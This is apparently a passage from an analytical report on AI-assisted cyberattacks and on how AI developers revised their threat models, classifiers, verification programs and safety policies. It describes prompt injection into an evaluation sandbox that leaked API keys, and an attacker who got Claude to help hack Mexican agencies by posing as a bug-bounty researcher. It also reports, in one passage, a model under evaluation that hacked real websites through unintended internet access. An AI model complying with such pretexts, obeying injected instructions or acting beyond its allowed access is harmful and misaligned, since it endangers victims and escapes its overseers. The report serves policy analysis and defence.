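GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies. In one of those intrusions, the actor stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The actor then turned to AI companies. At one of them, the actor inserted malicious instructions into an automated sandbox, an isolated environment for evaluations, and caused it to reveal its credentials, including the company's keys for several AI providers. The actor's attack system automatically switched to these keys and continued attacking the same company and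 others. In a later campaign, the actor used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in about four days.

GTG-50020's stated goal was to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The actor tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Developers' frameworks had covered theft of the model itself, which would require copying a very large and closely guarded file, but sending requests to an unreleased model would require only the credentials of someone with early access. Anthropic observed other groups seeking restricted models through vendors, evaluators and programs for trusted customers. A developer that shares an unreleased model with partners therefore depends on the security of every partner.

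Google also found an intruder who entered a company's cloud account with an exposed token, switched on AI services there, and tried to obtain more graphics chips to run them, according to SecurityBrief US. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which covers the same Google report, reports that marketplace prices for credentials more than doubled in 2026. That could mean that more criminals want credentials, or that credentials have become harder to steal.

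Much of account monitoring assumes that the account holder is the user, though developers had mostly left this unstated. The assumption fails when an attacker steals a key. Anthropic had improved its system for matching accounts against known signs of North Korean workers, but an attacker with a stolen key appears under the name, payment details and history of a real business. Anthropic had also considered, in its 2025 policy, restricting advanced cyber abilities to approved customers, but an attacker who can steal an approved customer's key could get around that restriction too.

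A thief's extra requests are also hard to notice. If a company normally sends 200,000 requests a day and a thief adds 1,000, traffic rises by half a percent, which is probably less than the normal daily variation. Once the developer finds the misuse, blocking the key may shut down the owner's product, and a thief who holds twenty keys can use the next one.

Filters that examine the content of requests do not depend on the assumption, because a request to break into a server has the same text whoever sends it. They become less reliable if the stolen key belongs to a security company, whose normal requests may look much like an attacker's. Some accounts have no genuine holder. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who registered accounts automatically, used up the free trials and moved on to new accounts.

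### Cases that other companies reported

Critics of Anthropic's November 2025 report complained that it contained no indicators of compromise. The September report lists indicators, including internet addresses and domains, for most of the hacking cases. It lists none for GTG-10007, the group with the most extensive claims about undiscovered software flaws. Readers can also compare Anthropic's cases with investigations by companies that did not supply the models.

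Amazon's researchers found a publicly accessible server where an attacker had left AI-generated attack plans, details of victims and source code. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the campaign to a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money. Between January 11 and February 18, the attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The devices had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, and the researchers saw no use of FortiGate software flaws.

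The number of devices is a poor measure of what AI added, because an ordinary script can try common passwords on thousands of devices. It also overstates the number of victims, since some organizations owned several of the devices. AI contributed more after the attacker got in. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan the next steps. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's internal network, along with working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. The attacker copied the full password databases of several organizations and tried to get into their backup servers, which often comes before ransomware.

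AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. This rating is better supported than most because the attacker's own notes record the failures. The attacker could not fix broken attack code, could not adapt when a network differed from the AI's plan, and gave up on well-defended targets.

The case therefore supports only part of Anthropic's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." AI let this person attack many networks but seldom helped them get past good defenses. Developers have released stronger models since February, so a similar attacker might get further now. The campaign still resembles the cheap, large-scale attacks on poorly secured organizations that Google DeepMind warned of in its 2024 and 2025 frameworks.

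A hacker also reportedly used AI to break into Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, concluded that one person had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and that Claude Code executed about 75% of the commands sent to government computers (SC Media, *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*). Gambit had found the attacker's long conversations with Claude in publicly available material, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

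The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty program, in which organizations pay outsiders to find flaws. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news account in which Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts. This was mainly a failure of safeguards, because the attacker got past the model's training by claiming to do legitimate security work, as in the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025.

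The size of the theft is in dispute. Gambit reported nearly 195 million taxpayer records, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the total, if correct, must include companies, duplicates or old entries. SC Media noted that the tax authority and the electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. Gambit also published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had good reason to want attention.

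In its *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), Check Point Research considers the evidence for this attack stronger than the evidence for GTG-1002, because investigators recovered a forensic record of it. Such a record can show what the attacker asked for and which commands the agent ran. It may be less reliable about how much data left each agency, especially where it depends on an agent's own summary.

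*AI in the Breach*, by a second company, Dragos, analyzes more than 350 files from this record. The files, mostly AI-written scripts, came from an intrusion at a water utility serving Monterrey. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and write tools, and OpenAI's models for analysis. Gambit had asked Dragos to help, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

At the utility, the attacker tried to get from the office network to the systems that control physical equipment. The attempt failed at a login screen, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems*. Of these cases, this came closest to the attacks on critical infrastructure that developers had feared. The failure is only mild evidence about Claude's limits, because the attempt might have succeeded against a weaker password.

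The attackers in the FortiGate and Mexican cases each combined models from at least two companies, but the published tests of Claude and Gemini covered each developer's own models. Two models that each fall short of a threshold could do more together than either could alone. Neither case shows how much the combination helped.

The outside investigators learned much of this from files that attackers had left exposed, so their cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. Anthropic's cases also have a gap, since they leave out anyone it failed to notice.

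### Familiar techniques and new flaws

Anthropic wrote that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, but the labor had become cheaper. Mandiant had likewise found that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organizational failures. The Next Web summed up the hacking cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". CyberScoop ran a more alarming headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

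The Next Web's version is easier to support. Anthropic asserted that a year earlier these campaigns would have needed many skilled people, but it published neither an estimate of the labor involved nor a comparison with similar groups that did not use AI. Labor costs still matter a great deal to victims, because an attacker with cheap agents can profitably rob organizations that were previously not worth the effort.

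The September report also describes attackers using Claude to find undocumented flaws. GTG-10007's agents took apart the software inside security products and network devices, identified possible flaws, and wrote code to exploit them. They tested the code on laboratory copies and revised it until it worked. One of these automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

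Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because finding a new flaw by known methods does not count as a new technique. The older threat models had already covered this pathway, in OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's ASL-4 scenario. The developers were right to include it, even though the campaigns of 2025 had made it seem less urgent than the use of ordinary tools at scale.

It is less clear how far attackers had got. Anthropic reported that GTG-10007 used its own laboratory to confirm several previously unknown flaws, but did not say that the manufacturers had confirmed any. The group also tried to break into government organizations through the same kinds of devices, but Anthropic did not say whether it used the new flaws to do so. "Possible" zero-days may include false alarms, which agents often produce.

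The hacktivist's case gives stronger evidence for a single flaw. The hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The attack gave administrator access to at least four victims' sites.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported another example, in which criminals were preparing to use a zero-day on a large scale. It had high confidence that they had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, which let someone with a valid password bypass the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google helped the tool's vendor respond and may have prevented the attack. It inferred the use of AI from the code's style, which included textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. A human programmer could imitate these features but would have little reason to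 invent a score.

Google also saw a rise in the number of zero-days known to be exploited. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that attackers exploited 22 in August, up from an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026. The August figure covers only one month, and the count does not show which attackers used AI. Better detection could also have raised it.

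### What people still decided

Anthropic said that AI was becoming more autonomous in attacks, but that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from stolen data. It also said that several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step.

The second caution is a problem for any threat model that measures danger by how much an agent can do alone, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's largely did in 2025. If a closely supervised agent can cause some of the worst damage, a model can be dangerous well before it can run a whole operation. Anthropic did not say which breaches it meant, so outsiders cannot check how much Claude contributed to them.

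Anthropic did describe some stages that ran without a person. GTG-50020's agents looked for weaknesses in live websites and exploited them without supervision. GTG-20006 used scheduled jobs to renew stolen login tokens and copy victims' files from the cloud.

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a case that went further, in which attackers used a system named exploit_agent. The system used several AI models, some of them running on the attackers' own machines, where no AI provider could see the requests. Its agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after each security update to find the flaw that the update had fixed. They then wrote an attack and ran it against sites that had not yet installed the update. Google found the system on an exposed server, along with data stolen from victims. The comments in its files were in Russian, and the stolen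 data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

Otto describes this as an attack that AI ran from start to finish. Both Otto and Markovic quote a narrower claim from Google, that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time". People still built the system and presumably decided which software it should watch. A note in its settings called it a "pilot", and neither article gives the number of sites the system entered.

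The case is still important because attackers built exploit_agent to rob real victims, whereas the agents that breached Hugging Face in July were models under evaluation. The attackers also did not need to approve each attack, which GTG-1002's operators had to do a year earlier.

The automation also produced many failures. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, according to Otto. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. An attacker who runs such programs automatically can tolerate a high failure rate, because each attempt takes little effort. Defenders have to spend time finding out which ones work.

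## How developers revised their threat models and safeguards

After the campaigns of 2025, Anthropic changed how it detects misuse and restricted what its most capable models will do for unverified users. It changed its written threat models much less. In February 2026, the company dropped hacking from its main safety framework, although it covers hacking in a separate document written to comply with a California law.

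### Detection and account bans

After the August 2025 report, Anthropic began building a classifier for extortion like GTG-2002's and improved its matching of accounts to known North Korean groups. Later changes drew on the study of 832 banned accounts. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk attackers and expanded its probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity.

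Anthropic was also developing ways to detect behavior that MITRE's catalog does not describe. Its examples were a model carrying out many steps of an attack by itself, deciding where to go next in a network, or using hacking tools through MCP. GTG-1002's system did all three. No other safeguard is as clearly linked to a particular campaign, but Anthropic was still developing this one almost nine months after it detected the group.

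Most steps in an attack seem harmless individually, so it helps to look at a whole series of requests. If a classifier flags only 2% of an attacker's requests and the flags are independent, an attacker who sends 200 requests has a 98% chance of triggering at least one. But if the classifier also flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, a legitimate programmer who sends 200 has an 18% chance of triggering one. A single flag is therefore a better reason to investigate an account than to close it. Anthropic had planned for this problem in October 2024, when it described future safeguards aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A small model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model for detailed analysis.

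Guru and colleagues gave no figures for how many attackers the new detectors catch or how quickly they catch them. The 2026 cases do not show faster detection. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 within two weeks of the first activity it could confirm, while the hacktivist's campaign in spring 2026 ran for a month. This comparison is unfair to the newer detectors because the hacktivist used stolen keys and GTG-1002 apparently did not.

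Anthropic has also missed hacking by its own models during tests. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's review of the company's August 2026 assessment of its models, describes an evaluation in which the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only later, when events at OpenAI prompted a review. Monitoring a developer's own tests differs from monitoring customers, but the episode suggests that a developer may miss hacking even when it has the logs.

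### Blocking requests and verifying defenders

An account ban often comes too late to protect the first victims, as it did with GTG-2002. By June 2026, Anthropic had added safeguards to its most capable models that check each request and immediately block prohibited activity. This includes developing ransomware and stealing data in bulk, according to Guru and colleagues.

Before the campaigns, Anthropic had already planned to use classifiers in its weapons safeguards. In the 2024 design, one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer as it is generated, so the system can intervene before the answer is complete. The campaigns probably helped persuade Anthropic to extend this technique to hacking.

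Hacking requests are harder to filter than weapons requests because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things, such as scanning a network for weak points. Anthropic now routes the riskier hacking requests through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals keep using the models for defensive work. Under a similar process in the 2024 plan, Anthropic would consider whether a partner was trustworthy and the intended use beneficial before relaxing safeguards.

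Verification is the change best supported by evidence from the campaigns. GTG-2002, GTG-1002 and the hacker who attacked Mexican government agencies all claimed to be doing legitimate security work. Anthropic can check such claims outside the chat, so a false claim alone should no longer be enough to get its models' help.

Attackers can use stolen keys to get past verification. A filter that judges one request at a time could miss an attack split into small tasks, as GTG-1002's was. Guru and colleagues described the blocking only for Anthropic's most capable models, so attackers may be able to switch to a weaker model.

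None of the hacking cases that Anthropic (2026) reported in September involved its Fable or Mythos models. Effective safeguards would produce this result, but attackers may also have had little access to these models. Mowshowitz mentions that relatively few people had adopted Fable 5, and a smaller group of users would probably include fewer attackers.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

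On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for general release. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic gave access only to a small group of large technology companies whose software many other services depend on, hoping to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes the program, Project Glasswing, as differential access, meaning that selected defenders get a capability before everyone else does.

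The benefit depends on how long the defenders' lead lasts. If attackers will have an equally capable model in six months, and a software company needs three months to find and fix its worst flaws, its customers have three months to install the updates. The lead could be shorter in practice, since Fortune reported that OpenAI was already preparing a model that might match Mythos in cybersecurity. Each update can also help attackers find the flaw it fixes, as the exploit_agent case later showed.

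Anthropic's published reasons for the restriction concern what the model could do, rather than what attackers had done with earlier models. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's strictest release decision therefore addressed the danger developers had feared from the beginning, the discovery of new exploits. Withholding Mythos does little to stop attackers who don't need new exploits, such as GTG-1002, which relied on known kinds of flaws and ordinary tools.

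### What changed in the system cards

In November 2025, shortly after disclosing the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In the cyber section of the model's system card, Anthropic cited that campaign and the "vibe hacking" extortion case. It wrote that the threat might change as models became more autonomous, and that this "could require us to reconsider the appropriate assessments we perform".

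The threat models remained close to the May 2025 versions. Anthropic dropped the labels "ASL-3" and "ASL-4" but kept most of the content. It still listed a rise in small attacks and expected the most serious danger to come mainly from new vulnerabilities and exploits.

Anthropic also left out two useful parts of the May text. One was the mention of a harness with built-in specialist knowledge, the closest thing in the document to GTG-1002's framework. The other was the estimate of what a rise in small attacks would cost.

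Anthropic also seems to have reused the conclusion, writing again that the model "does not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It reported that a Claude model had succeeded on a network challenge unassisted for the first time, although it had already reported the same first for Claude Opus 4 in May.

Anthropic changed its explanation for having no cyber threshold. In March 2025, it wrote that it did not know where to set one. In November, it wrote that it was unsure whether a cyberattack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths "in a single incident", because none had done so before.

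This explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own threat models, because a rise in small attacks spreads the damage across many incidents. Ten thousand attacks that cost $20 million each would do $200 billion in damage, yet none would count as catastrophic. Anthropic could study this danger, but under its definition of a catastrophe, the danger would never trigger a response.

By February 2026, most of the tests had become too easy for Claude models. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, taken from Anthropic's system card, with Claude Opus 4's scores from nine months earlier.

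| Challenges solved | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 13 of 13 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 16 of 18 |
| Exploiting software on a remote server | 5 of 9 | 5 of 7 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Networks of several machines | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Cybench | 22 of 39 | 37 of 37 |

The comparison is rough because the totals differ, but the direction is clear. Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's most capable model at the time, yet it solved all of the network challenges, which Anthropic was still calling "particularly informative indicators of risk". Either the model had become dangerous or the challenges had never been very good indicators of catastrophic risk.

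Anthropic did not choose between these explanations in the card. It repeated its statement from the Claude Opus 4.6 card that the benchmarks could no longer track progress. It promised harder tests and more monitoring for misuse, "even in the absence of formal RSP thresholds". The card's cyber sections do not repeat the earlier assurance about catastrophic capabilities. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 with the same ASL-3 safeguards as Opus 4.6.

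### Cyber in the Responsible Scaling Policy

A week later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced Version 2.2 and dropped the entry on cyber operations. Two of the new policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one concerns the automation of research. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still had no cyber threshold. Anthropic's change log explains the revisions made after Version 3.0 without mentioning hacking or any case of misuse.

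In the same month that Anthropic rewrote its policy, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that every member company's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that "Cyber Operations is fully gone", even though OpenAI and Google both treated it as a core test. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic had removed it because its models would meet any threshold. The saturated scores make that plausible, but the doubts about single-incident catastrophes that Anthropic had published three months earlier are enough to explain the removal.

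Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The August 2026 report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out cyber risks, which Mowshowitz called "odd, even now." He understood the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough by itself, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with it in practice.

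Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company's compliance framework covers cyber offense and has tiers for evaluating models' abilities. However, Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company describes as its view of best practice, has no threshold for cyber offense.

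In December 2025, Anthropic's outline for a federal law named weapons and misaligned AI as examples of serious risks. According to The Next Web, its later proposal lists the large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities among four catastrophic risks. Anthropic cited Mythos Preview's capabilities as evidence for including it.

OpenAI also seems to have responded mainly to what its models could do, since it began planning for the High level in cybersecurity after their capture-the-flag scores rose. METR's December 2025 list of frameworks still includes OpenAI's Version 2, which was written before any of the main campaigns. Google DeepMind had by then updated its framework from Version 2.0 to 3.0.

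### How the new rules would treat the old cases

The table shows how Anthropic's documents and safeguards since November 2025 would apply to the main cases. None of the cases would reach a threshold in the current Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Case | In a threat model? | Tested before release? | What would act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean remote workers | No | No | Usage policy and account bans |
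| GTG-2002's data extortion | Yes, as part of a rise in small attacks | Only the break-in | Blocking of bulk data theft |
| GTG-1002's espionage | Yes, as elite groups running parallel operations | Partly, with tests that newer models have outgrown | Verification of security testers, and detection of autonomous attacks |
| Attacks through stolen keys in 2026 | The attacks, but not the stolen access | Only the break-in | Filters that judge the request, whoever sends it |

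Safety frameworks barely cover employment fraud. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four main risks: cyber offense, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to fraud, but the template limits it to deception aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, which excludes a North Korean worker who fools one hiring manager. Meta's thresholds include large-scale fraud and might cover North Korean employment fraud if Meta counted all the workers together.

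Mass small-scale theft fits the template more easily. The template's definition of cyber offense includes making it significantly easier for malicious people to start hacking, and it mentions large-scale data theft among the harms. But the threshold METR gives as an example depends on whether a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. This threshold has the same weakness as the tests of 2025, because a model could fall short of it and still help someone steal from 17 organizations with weak gateways.

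### Whether frameworks should cover smaller harms

Developers defend narrow frameworks by saying that other policies and research cover the remaining risks. In Version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it wants the document to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that its usage policy and societal impacts research address other concerns. This approach is reasonable for employment fraud, because no test of a model's abilities could distinguish the fraudulent workers' requests from ordinary programming.

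*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, makes a broader case against rigid commitments. Each one takes staff away from other safety work, and staff who find one unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, or turn against safety rules in general. A company should therefore make a firm commitment only if it can predict well enough what will be needed. The essay does not apply this argument to hacking in particular, but it fits, because Claude models outgrew Anthropic's cyber tests within nine months and a threshold tied to those tests would have become outdated just as quickly.

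Anthropic's actions since then partly support the defense. The company restricted Mythos Preview, built filters for hacking and started verifying defenders, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold.

The same essay also contains a good argument for the other side. Its author believes that the Responsible Scaling Policy's commitments on weapons led Anthropic to build stronger defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than it otherwise would have. Such defenses need help from many departments with other priorities, and a written commitment gave those departments a common goal. Safeguards against hacking need the same cooperation, but the policy no longer mentions hacking, so it gives the departments no such goal.

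Unwritten safeguards are also easier to weaken. When Anthropic endorsed the California law, it argued that formal requirements stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows. By that reasoning, a written commitment to keep blocking and verification for hacking would be more reliable than the current practice alone. The compliance framework may include part of that commitment, but the law requiring the framework concerns catastrophic risks, so the framework is a weak guarantee against ordinary theft.

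This division of labor leaves no one responsible for the total loss from many small attacks. Investigators who enforce a usage policy deal with individual accounts, while the people who apply a safety framework assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Thousands of small thefts can add up to a very large loss even when both groups do their jobs well.

Warnings can also fail to pass between the two groups. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention the espionage campaign, although some employees already knew about it. The information had reached the people who wrote about the tests by November, when the Opus 4.5 card mentioned the campaign. Three months later, Anthropic removed the policy entry that the warning might have changed.

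Mowshowitz's criticism of the August 2026 Risk Report suggests why real cases should count for more than a developer's own scenarios. If a developer has dealt with eight listed threats, that is little evidence that it can handle unlisted ones, because it prepared for those eight. Mowshowitz was writing about AI systems that act against their developers, but the argument applies equally to human attackers. Criminals and spies choose their methods without regard to the threat model, so their campaigns test it more fairly than the developer's scenarios can.

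Under METR's template, a developer would use monitoring data and reports of serious incidents to decide which risks to assess, and would normally repeat the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. A company could use this evidence without setting a threshold for every kind of crime. For example, it could require new tests whenever its investigators found ten extortion campaigns in a quarter, even if each one stole little.
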